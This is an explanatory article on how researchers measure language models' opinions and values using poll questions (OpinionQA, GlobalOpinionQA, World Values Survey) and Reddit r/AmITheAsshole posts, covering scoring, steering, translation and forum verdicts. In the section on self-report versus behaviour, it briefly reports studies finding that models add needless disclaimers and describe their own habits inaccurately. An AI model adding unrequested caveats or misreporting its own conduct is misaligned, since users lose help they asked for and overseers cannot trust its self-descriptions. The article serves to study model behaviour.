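# Measuring the opinions and values of language models with survey questions and Reddit posts

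## What it means to measure a model's opinions

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily answer questions about gun control, abortion and family quarrels. Since about 2022 researchers, and later the companies that build the models, have tried to find out which views those answers express. Their usual method, borrowed from the social sciences, is to give a model questions from opinion polls or posts from the discussion site Reddit and compare its answers with what people said. These are *subjective prompts*, questions or tasks on which informed people can reasonably disagree. They have no answer key, so whoever uses them has to decide what to compare the model's answers with.

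### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. But a researcher with access to the probabilities can skip the draw. If the next token has to be the letter of a multiple-choice option, a single run of the model gives the probability of every option.

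The probabilities come from training, which has two main phases. In the first, a developer trains the model to predict the next token across a huge body of books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who writes many characters, because to continue a forum argument well, it must capture the aims and manner of each person arguing. A base model therefore has no single speaker whose opinions a survey could measure.

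*Tuning* is further training in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters, using dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developer wants. It can substantially change the opinions a model expresses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put poll questions to nine models, some base and some tuned. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderate, lower-income Americans, while the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans. One of the tuned models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even where people were split.

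Those models are long out of use, but the narrowing persists. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three recent base models and their tuned versions each answer 59 poll questions on economics in free text, as if they were survey respondents. The base version's spread of answers was closer to the human spread in every comparison. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the percentages directly, the tuned versions generally did better. So tuning seems to preserve much of what a model has learned about how people's opinions differ, while narrowing the range of answers it gives when acting as a respondent.

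A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's message. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can shift the answers because every probability the model computes depends on the text so far. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces a long system prompt from real use. It includes an instruction to answer legal and financial questions with facts "rather than confident recommendations", which matters for any attempt to measure what the model advises. On politics, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model during tuning for replies that avoid partisan stances, then using a system prompt with instructions to the same end. The company found that the prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof. Anthropic explained ahead of the 2026 US midterms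 that the prompt adds these instructions to every conversation on its own site. Programmers who access the same model directly can leave them out, so a study that names the model but not the system prompt only partly describes what it tested.

### Two subjective prompts

Ask a model for 347 × 28 and there is one right answer, 9,716. A tester can ask a thousand such questions and report the share that came out right. Now take a question from a poll by the Pew Research Center, an American survey organisation. In substance it reads:

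> How much does the ease with which people can legally get guns contribute to ...

The question is partly factual, since researchers can study where the guns used in crimes come from. But "a fair amount" has no fixed meaning, and people who accept the same figures can still disagree about which answer they support. Pew Research Center's *America's Complex Relationship With Guns* reports that 60% of American adults chose one of the first two answers in a 2017 survey. The share was 76% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, and 39% among Republicans and people who lean Republican. It was 44% among gun owners and 67% among non-owners.

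Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's next-token probabilities are 0.36 for A, 0.24 for B, 0.12 for C, 0.03 for D and 0.05 for E, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens that are not answer letters. Santurkar and colleagues would discard that 0.20, treat E, the refusal option, separately, and rescale the other four so that they sum to one. That gives 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04, which is the model's *opinion distribution* on this question. The first two options add up to 80%, which is close to the figure for Democrats, 20 points above the figure for the country as a whole and about twice the figure for Republicans, but the calculation does not determine which of these comparisons matters.

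The Reddit material looks quite different. On the forum r/AmITheAsshole people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. An invented post in that style:

> AITA for leaving my brother's birthday dinner after one drink? He booked a place he knows I can't afford. I told him the week before that I'd come for a drink and then go, and he said "fine, whatever". So I paid for my drink, hugged him, and left before the food came. Now he says I humiliated him in front of his girlfriend's parents, who I didn't know were coming. Mum thinks I should have put the meal on a card for once.

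Readers reply with one of five labels. YTA blames the poster, NTA blames the other party, ESH blames both, NAH blames neither, and INFO means the post leaves out something decisive. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model with the same five labels and asks for a paragraph of explanation. Unlike the gun options, the labels are not ordered from more to less, so it is unclear how far ESH is from NTA. The post gives only one party's account. The replies come from whoever happened to read the post and cared enough to answer, rather than from a sample of American adults like Pew's.

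### Three things "a model's opinion" can mean

In one sense, measuring a model's opinions means finding out whose views its answers resemble. Santurkar and colleagues take this approach, which requires a group of people to compare the model with. A model whose probabilities on the gun question split 60 to 40, as American adults did, matches the population without taking a side. A model can also take a side so firmly that it matches no group. The answers of text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which caricatures Democratic opinion because real Democrats disagree with one another.

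A model's opinion can also mean the *stance* of its text, which is what an answer or essay affirms. This is what most people have in mind when they call a chatbot left-wing. Stance depends heavily on the request. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models and found that all six would argue either side at nearly full strength when told to, with almost no trace of the side they picked when they had to choose. A subtler problem is that when a model says "yes" to a statement, it may only be showing a general tendency to agree, as *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The tester can tell only by also presenting the reversed statement, because a model that agrees with both versions hasn't shown a stance on the issue.

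The last sense concerns what the model *favours when it acts or advises*. When someone asks whether to apologise to the brother, the reply leans one way, perhaps without stating a principle. *Think Again!* (2025), which introduces an opinion test, warns that a position stated in reply to a direct question may not carry over into advice. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues studied choices rather than statements by offering 20 models pairs of tasks and requiring each model to carry out the one it picked. Requests for an ethical judgment were among the least chosen tasks for all 20 models, which is a concern for anyone planning to give models many forum posts that ask for one.

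The evidence so far is that models' answers about themselves only weakly match what they choose or do. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values and then a large set of choices built from 3,000 Reddit posts. The results correlated at only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for 47 people who did the same was 0.41, so people show a similar gap. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found an even weaker link, 0.09, between models' descriptions of their own habits, such as adding needless disclaimers, and human ratings of what they did.

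Those two studies deal with broad values and habits, while Pradhan and colleagues come closer to opinion polling, with 50 questions on public policy. When giving advice on these questions, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. Under *forced choice*, an instruction to pick one of the listed options and nothing else, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%. Studying only the advice would have missed this difference, and studying only the forced choices would have made Muse seem opinionated, though it stated a view of its own in none of its 282 scored policy replies.

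### Does the model have opinions of its own?

Santurkar and colleagues explain in a footnote that "LM opinions" is shorthand. They do not think models have opinions of their own, and regard them as reflecting the opinions of the humans involved in their design. Whether this is right depends partly on what an opinion is. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an old distinction from social psychology, in which an attitude is a durable orientation toward something and an opinion is its visible expression. By that definition, a model's answer counts as an opinion only if it expresses a durable attitude.

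There is good reason to doubt that a language model has a view before it answers. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can make each reply fit the earlier ones without fixing on an object, so the range of possible objects shrinks as the game goes on. It could likewise produce an answer about guns that fits the conversation so far without having a view beforehand. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) accordingly advises caution about crediting simple chatbots with beliefs, but allows that it can be useful to think of them as playing someone who has beliefs. Marks and colleagues similarly think it risky to attribute beliefs to the language model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, the character that tuning has shaped, much as one speaks of the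 beliefs of a character in a novel.

Pradhan and colleagues, however, found a leaning that persists from one conversation to another and can affect what the user reads. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect whether a user's lean agreed with the side the model picks under forced choice. Ministral 14B follows the user's political lean almost perfectly, so its text doesn't reveal its own side. The classifier still identified that side with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. When the researchers pushed the internal activity in the opposite direction, the advice reversed in two of the three models whose internals they could access. Such a leaning is still far from a belief. It also doesn't refute the footnote, because a stable leaning may come entirely from the people who wrote the model's training text and rated its answers.

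### Why people measure

One reason to measure a model's opinions is that they may influence its users. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested 25 models on everyday dilemmas. Where people were evenly divided, repeated answers from a single model agreed more than 90% of the time on average. A model that gives millions of users the same advice nudges them all in one direction, though how strongly is less certain. Pradhan and colleagues cite experiments in which a chatbot's advice changed people's judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and another in which the effect of ordinary conversation was too small to detect.

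Measuring a model's opinions can also show whether it reflects some groups' views better than others'. Santurkar and colleagues found that every model they tested was poor at reflecting the views of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports a closer match with opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt.

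Another reason to measure models' opinions is to keep a check on whoever builds the models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes the fear that governments will slant models toward the ruling party. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump signed an order in July 2025 barring US federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". Applying such a rule requires a test, which in turn requires a definition of neutrality. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* argues that "bias" is the wrong word, because it implies a departure from a neutral point that nobody has defined.

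### A short history, and the steps of the work

Researchers first used Reddit posts and survey questions in separate lines of work. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) collected posts from r/AmITheAsshole to study everyday morality, with better AI as a long-term goal. In the same year, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave a model the demographic profiles of real participants in American election surveys and compared its answers with theirs, while other groups gave models political quizzes and found that they leaned left. Santurkar and colleagues turned Pew's polls into a systematic test in 2023, and Esin Durmus and colleagues soon extended the idea to surveys from many countries. In 2024, Ma and colleagues reviewed the growing body of work, found conflicting results, and warned that the method of asking could change the finding. Developers then built their own tests. OpenAI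 justified its version by arguing that existing ones covered only a small part of everyday use. Studies have since become much larger, and *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports about 31.8 million queries to 106 models.

Ma and colleagues sort the work into input, model, output and evaluation. The steps below also include the decisions that those headings leave implicit.

1. Build the prompts, from a survey item such as the one on guns or a post such as the one about the dinner.
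2. Choose a *standard*, meaning whatever the answers will be compared with: all adults, Republicans, the forum's readers, a range of views, neutrality.
3. Get the model to answer, by reading its token probabilities, forcing a choice or letting it write freely.
4. Score the answers against the standard.
5. Test the score, by changing the wording or the order of the options and seeing whether it holds.
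6. Check the result against ordinary use, where people rarely ask a chatbot to pick a letter from A to E.

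## Building prompts from public opinion surveys

Surveys are an attractive source of prompts largely because their questions, like Pew's on guns, have already been extensively tested. According to Santurkar and colleagues, Pew's researchers pick topics that matter to the public, the press and policymakers, then try out wordings in focus groups and trial interviews. They often ask a question in open form first and use people's answers to write the response options. Sixty panel members who respond quickly take each finished poll early so that staff can catch mistakes.

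The options usually run in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", so a researcher can tell whether two different answers are close or far apart. The answers come from a panel of about 10,000 Americans, whom Pew recruits by writing to random addresses, and Pew knows each panellist's age, party, religion and income. Because the people who reply never exactly match the country's population, Pew gives each of them a weight. In an invented example, under-30s make up 20% of adults but only 10% of a poll's respondents, and 60% of them and 40% of everyone else say "a great deal". If every respondent counts equally, the overall share saying "a great deal" is 42%. Counting each young respondent twice and each of the others slightly less than once raises it to 44%, which is the better estimate for the country.

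### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built their dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 of these polls, which Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on topics such as guns, driverless vehicles, trust in science and family life. Each poll had between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents, and together they yielded 1,498 multiple-choice questions. Because they gave the model each question separately, the researchers rewrote those that referred back to an earlier one and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. Where Pew asked about a list of items, such as how much each of several things affects the respondent's happiness, the researchers made each item a separate question, for example one about money and another about exercise.

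They then worked out the human opinion distribution for each question:

D_H(q) = Σ w_h F(h, q)

The sum runs over the people h in a group H. F(h, q) marks the option that person h chose on question q, and w_h is that person's weight, with the weights in a group adding up to one. The researchers computed this sum for all respondents and for 60 groups, each defined by one of 12 traits, including region, age, education, income, religion and party. A widowed Republican from Texas, for example, counts among the widowed, among Republicans and among Southerners, but the dataset has no separate figure for widowed Southern Republicans. The researchers also sorted the questions by hand into 23 broad topics and 40 narrower ones, to check whether a model that gives liberal answers on one topic also does so on others.

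The prompts for measuring a model's representativeness contained only the question and the options. The prompts for measuring steerability also specified a group in one of three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description in free text, or as an instruction to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat.

The nine models they tested came from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Every one of the 60 human groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. As for which groups the models came closest to, the scores for one base model and one tuned model show the pattern, on a scale where 1 means that two opinion distributions match perfectly:

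| Group | ada (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.810 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Family income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |

Each column shows the familiar shift towards liberal and richer Americans after tuning, but the gaps within a column are small. Liberals were text-davinci-003's best match among the political groups, yet it was further from them than ada was, because it put almost all its probability on one option. When the researchers sharpened each group's answers until nearly everything sat on the group's most common choice, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. The high scores for ada also need some caution, because it was the smallest of the nine models, and a model that spreads its probability loosely over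 the options is never very far from a divided public.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resembled the people OpenAI had described hiring to rate answers for an earlier model. Those raters were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. The researchers don't claim that the raters caused the resemblance, because OpenAI has not published who rated the answers for its commercial models. The topic labels also show that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were not liberal on every topic, since both gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion.

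Steering helped only a little. The researchers steered the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions and, for each question, kept whichever of the three methods worked best, which makes steering look more effective. Every model except ada then matched the groups' opinions somewhat better. In most cases the match improved by about the same amount for every group, so the groups that a model had matched badly before were still the ones it matched worst.

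### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, replaced American groups with countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic project that has polled people around the world about religion, family, politics and morals since 1981. For each country, the researchers used the unweighted share of respondents who chose each option. They then ran three experiments on one Anthropic model.

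In the first, they asked the questions as written. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were also far more lopsided than opinion in any of the countries compared. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

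Next, the researchers named a country in the prompt and asked how someone from there would answer. On average, the model's answers became most similar to those of the named country, but answers to individual questions could become stereotypes. With no country in the prompt, the model assigned a probability of 0.8% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. With Russia in the prompt, it assigned 73.9%, citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. About 31% of Russians hold that view, the same share as in the United States, and 42% find such sex acceptable, an option to which the model gave 0.5%.

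In the last experiment, the researchers left the country out of the prompt and had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Native speakers who checked 100 questions rated the translations above 4.6 out of 5, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the results. Translating the questions did not make the model's answers resemble those of people who speak the language. When the researchers asked in Turkish whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests, the model sided with free speech, although 57% of Turks side with the government. When they asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it chose the majority view.

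### Newer sets from the World Values Survey

Most later work on countries uses the survey's seventh wave. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 93,728 respondents in 64 countries, interviewed between 2017 and 2022. Each country's sample must be nationally representative and include at least 1,200 adults, who answer a translation of one English master questionnaire. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), whose title refers to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, prefers this single survey to a combination of regional ones, which differ in their questions, sampling and dates. However, *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) notes that some scholars doubt whether answers to the same question are comparable across countries.

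*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* compared newer models' answers to 144 of the questions with opinions in 66 countries and territories. GPT-5 had the highest average match, 0.86 on the same scale as OpinionQA. DeepSeek-R1, which comes from a Chinese company, matched opinions in the United States (0.90) more closely than those in China (0.82). This suggests that a developer's location is a poor guide to whose opinions its model reflects.

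The same study's translation results seem to contradict those of Durmus and colleagues. Using the survey's official Chinese wording raised DeepSeek-R1's match with China from 0.82 to 0.85. Telling it in English to answer as a Chinese person raised the match to 0.86, and doing both raised it to 0.88. For GPT-5 and Germany, however, translation made no real difference, while naming the country raised the score from 0.88 to 0.91. The tasks also differed, because Durmus and colleagues read the model's probabilities for each option, whereas the newer prompts ask for percentages "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". When that request is in Chinese, the obvious people to think of are Chinese, so the gain may come from a better guess about whom the question concerns rather than from a change in the views the model expresses when it answers for itself.

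*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, July 2026) fits this reading. The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions in seven languages and had them pick options instead of estimating percentages. They compared four prompts: the translated question alone, the same question after "I am from Egypt" (or another country), an instruction to answer as if from that country, and a request to predict how someone from there would answer. They measured each answer's distance from the country's real opinion distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much closer it was than the model's answer to the unmodified English question.

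| Model | Translation only | "I am from..." | Answer as if from... | Predict the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translation alone moved the answers of three of the four models slightly away from those of the people who speak the language. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, but it only reduced GPT-5.4's distance from 0.343 to 0.270. That distance could never have reached zero, because a model that gives one answer cannot match a population that is split. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, so its result is less certain.

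The gains also varied by topic and country. Predictions improved most on questions about religion, while trust in institutions and views of democracy remained difficult to predict. Predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States improved little, and Qwen's were worse than its plain English answers for all three. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, well-known contrasts between countries better than subtle ones.

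Naming a country in the prompt also tends to make the simulated people too alike. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) had six small open models answer 31 of the survey's questions as people from 14 countries, each with a stated sex, region, class and education. On a scale of 0 to 100, answers differed by 37.9 on average between real respondents from different countries, but by only 17.5 to 31.2 between simulated ones, even before the researchers did any tuning of their own.

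### Adapting the questions

The World Values Survey has well over 250 questions, and researchers differ widely on which ones suit a model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) keeps 193, *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) uses 21, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses one. Other researchers reuse an existing selection, so one team's choices spread to later studies. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a 36-question set from an earlier benchmark, WorldValuesBench, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses 16 questions from the same benchmark.

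OpinionQA kept some personal questions that no model can answer for itself, such as how many of the guns in your home are loaded and how far you trust your spouse with money. A model's answers to these can resemble some group's answers, and the resemblance counts towards the overall score even though it is hard to call it an opinion. Questions like the one about loaded guns also make sense only for some respondents, and pollsters often ask only those people. The "public" in the comparison may then be gun owners alone. *Aplaud* (2026), which adapts models to individual users, avoids this problem by using only questions that Pew asked everyone.

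Wedgwood and colleagues leave out questions about happiness, health, life satisfaction and trust in family. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* keeps happiness and health, which is reasonable when the model is playing a described person who could have both. But the descriptions in that study partly reveal the answers to two test questions, on women as political leaders and on homosexuality, because they include an index of values calculated partly from those answers. A good score on these two questions is therefore weaker evidence that the model can work out a person's views from their circumstances.

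Researchers can reword a question instead of dropping it. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, changed "your life" to "human life" so that models would refuse less often. But the people surveyed answered the original wording, and what matters in their own lives may not be what they think matters in human life generally. Rewording can change the meaning even more. The World Values Survey shows people a list of groups and asks which they would not like as neighbours. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) lists the item as whether it is important to have neighbours of a different race. Many people who would never object to such neighbours might still say that having them is not important, and a model that gave the same answer would look less tolerant than the humans in the data.

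When OpinionQA turns a survey's list of ten entries into ten questions, the list counts ten times as much in the average as a single question. Wedgwood and colleagues average the entries' scores and count the list once. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* drops the survey's list of qualities to encourage in children because respondents may choose up to five. None of these choices is wrong, but each gives a different average from the same answers.

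**Translation.** Machine translation is inexpensive and covers any language, but respondents heard the official version. Libovický therefore had native speakers correct machine translations into German and Czech against the official text. Without that step, a word that is stronger or weaker than the official one could shift the model's answers, and a researcher might mistake the shift for a cultural difference.

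**"Our country" and other local references.** GlobalOpinionQA includes a question on how satisfied people are with the way democracy works "in our country". Unless the prompt names a country, the model has to assume one, and a model trained mostly on English text will probably assume the United States. Some of its closeness to American opinion would then come from the question's wording. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* removes items that presuppose a nationality, along with those where interviewers fill in a local word, such as "churches". However, much political argument is about local issues, and a question set without them leans towards general values.

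Survey questions and the answers to them can become outdated. OpinionQA has an item that begins "Since President Trump was elected", which could now refer to a different election than it did when Pew asked it. GlobalOpinionQA asks whether the economic problems of Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's own country. The answers may be outdated even when the wording is not. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) takes some of its human data from a 2013 Pew survey. If opinion has changed since then, a model that reflects current opinion loses points.

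There is some evidence that models track recent opinion. On 75 questions that appear in the last three waves of the World Values Survey, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave more closely than the two before it. However, the researchers chose the countries for this comparison by how well the models matched the latest wave, which biases the result towards that wave.

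**Topics.** Pollsters ask about what is in the news or what their project was set up to study, and a test built from their questions has the same emphasis. OpinionQA has 155 questions on attitudes to gender, 73 on guns and four on abortion. In an average over questions, guns count about eighteen times as much as abortion, mainly because one of the 15 polls was about guns. The choice of topics matters even more in a small set. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses only one question, about the importance of God, on which countries differ greatly. Wedgwood and colleagues found that this is among the questions where naming a country helps most, so a test that uses it alone will probably make models look easier to steer than they are.

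OpinionQA is in English and asks about American issues, such as whether SAT scores should count in college admissions. It can show that a model is closer to liberal Americans than to conservative ones, but not how either group compares with people in Brazil or Poland. A model that seems to be on the left by American standards may therefore not be on the left by Brazilian or Polish standards.

Pew and the World Values Survey publish their questions and results, so language models have very likely been trained on both. A model could therefore reproduce the party split on guns from a report about the poll without having learned anything broader about how Democrats and Republicans think. The risk is greatest when the prompt asks for a prediction, because the model can answer by recalling a published table. Partly for this reason, *When Synthetic Users Fail* limits its American data to the 2016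 to 2024 waves of the long-running General Social Survey, which it describes as a partial remedy.

A model's explanation of its answer does not help identify wrong predictions about a country's opinions. In GlobalOpinionQA, the model predicted that most Turks would disagree that people are better off in a free market, and its explanation cited surveys and opinions it had seen from Turkish citizens. In the actual survey, most Turks agreed with the statement.

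*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites ten World Values Survey items as short scenarios, which makes memorised survey wording less useful and asks the model to make a decision instead of reporting a feeling. It then converts the probability of each answer back to the survey's scale and places the model on a map of cultures, with one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. The map is based on people's answers to direct questions, so placing the model there assumes that a probability of 0.7 in a scenario means the same as a person's rating of about 7 out of 10.

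## Building prompts from Reddit posts, polls and threads

Survey organisations keep their questions short so that every respondent understands them in the same way, but someone who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel usually tells the whole story. Researchers who want such detailed prompts have mostly found them on Reddit. The site has more than 100,000 active forums, called subreddits, where members post under pseudonyms and vote each other's contributions up or down. Its moral dilemmas come with a verdict, its polls with vote counts and its discussion threads with written arguments, so each can supply both a prompt and a human answer to compare with the model's.

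### Moral dilemmas and forum verdicts

Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi released Scruples, an early dataset of this kind, in 2020. It pairs 32,000 real-life anecdotes from r/AmITheAsshole with 625,000 judgments by the forum's readers. It keeps the spread of judgments on each anecdote, whereas many later studies used a single answer, the *forum verdict*.

Readers comment on a post with one of the five labels, and other readers vote on the comments. The label in the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) becomes the official forum verdict, even if it isn't the most common label. Suppose 100 people comment on the post about the brother's birthday dinner, 45 with NTA, 35 with NAH and 20 with ESH, and one of the ESH comments gets the highest score because it is the funniest. The forum verdict is then ESH. If a model answers NTA, a researcher who uses the forum verdict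 will mark it wrong, while one who uses the most common label will mark it right. A researcher who keeps the shares of all the labels can't mark any single answer right or wrong.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, used the top comment's label. They collected 13,205 posts from October 2022 to March 2023, then dropped unpopular posts, very short posts, and any that the poster or Reddit had removed. This left 10,826 posts, with an average of 44 labelled comments each. They gave seven models the forum's definitions of the labels in the system prompt and the unedited post as the user's message, and asked for one label and a paragraph of explanation. Each model judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged each post twice because of the cost.

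The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often two judges disagree, and D_e is how often they would disagree if their labels were shuffled at random among the posts. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Correcting for chance matters because the forum's verdict is NTA on 76.4% of the posts. A program that always answered NTA would match the forum that often, but its alpha, calculated from the forum's verdict shares, would be about −0.1.

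| Judge | NTA | YTA | Alpha with the forum | Alpha with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum verdict | 76.4% | 17% | | |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

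GPT-4 gave each verdict about as often as the forum did, but often to different posts, so its alpha is only 0.34. Random variation explains little of this disagreement, since GPT-4 mostly gave the same verdict when asked again. The three models at the bottom of the table are small, and their results may reflect how they handle the labels more than their moral judgment. Mistral 7B blamed both parties or neither in about three-quarters of its verdicts, compared with about 4% of the forum's. Llama 2 7B blamed the poster so regularly that its verdicts carry little information about individual posts. All seven models are now old, so the table is better evidence of how much models can differ on this task than of how current models would answer.

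One post in the study drew four different verdicts. The poster's sister, who has social anxiety, was too embarrassed to ask a shop assistant for a morning-after pill, and the poster refused to buy it for her. The top comment blamed the poster, arguing that a lesson in confidence was not worth an unwanted pregnancy. GPT-4 blamed nobody, Claude Haiku praised the poster for helping the sister to grow, and Gemma blamed both of them. Most of the models weighed support against independence and ignored the fact that the sister was trying to buy a morning-after pill. Comparing only the labels would have recorded the disagreement without showing that these models had overlooked the risk of pregnancy, which was the commenter's reason for blaming the poster.

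Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked for such differences across the whole set by training classifiers to detect six moral themes in the explanations. The models' explanations appealed to fairness more than Redditors' did, and to feelings less. GPT-4 was 15% more likely to clear the poster when it mentioned fairness, and Claude Haiku was nearly 30% less likely to clear the poster when it mentioned feelings. The themes don't show what caused a verdict, though, because a model may pick its label first and then generate a reason that fits it.

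The models did better as a group. On most posts, between three and five of the seven models agreed, and the more models chose NTA or YTA, the larger the share of commenters who chose the same label. Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that a collection of models approximates the forum's consensus. Their evidence, an average over many posts, supports using disagreement among models as a sign that people will disagree too, but it doesn't show that a majority of models would reach the forum's verdict on a given post.

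### Are models more lenient than Redditors?

Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, tested five newer models on 847 of the forum's top-rated posts from 2018 to 2025. They took the verdict from the official tag that moderators attach to a post and reduced the labels to two, counting NAH as NTA. After filtering out contested cases, they had 454 posts whose writers the forum had blamed and 393 whose writers it had cleared. They asked each model whether the person "acted like an asshole" and for a brief justification.

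| Model | Agreed when the forum blamed the poster | Agreed when the forum cleared the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.2% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 68.5% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.9% | 84.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 50.9% | 89.3% |

Excluding ties, the five models by majority vote excused 36.0% of the posters the forum had blamed and blamed 9.9% of those it had cleared. Li and colleagues call this a systematic bias towards leniency. Four of the models clearly show this bias, but Gemini agreed with the forum almost equally often on both kinds of post.

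The size of the bias also depends on the mix of posts. Blamed posters make up more than half of this set but only a small minority on the forum. In the proportions that Sachdeva and van Nuenen found, the forum would blame about 170 posters in every 1,000 and clear about 785. At the rates above, the models would excuse about 61 of the blamed posters and blame about 78 of the cleared ones, so they would blame slightly more people than the forum does. These rates might not carry over to ordinary posts, which are less popular and often less clear. Still, the study is good evidence that these models overlook faults that Redditors see, but weaker evidence that they blame fewer people overall.

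Another problem with filtering out contested posts is that those left are hardly subjective prompts. If nearly everyone agrees about a post, a model that disagrees may simply have misread the story. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo, Nozza and colleagues, keeps the disagreement by pairing each of its 1,618 dilemmas with a distribution of human judgments and with written reasons. It finds that models reproduce the human judgments only where people largely agree. Single-verdict tests therefore discard the posts on which models and people differ most.

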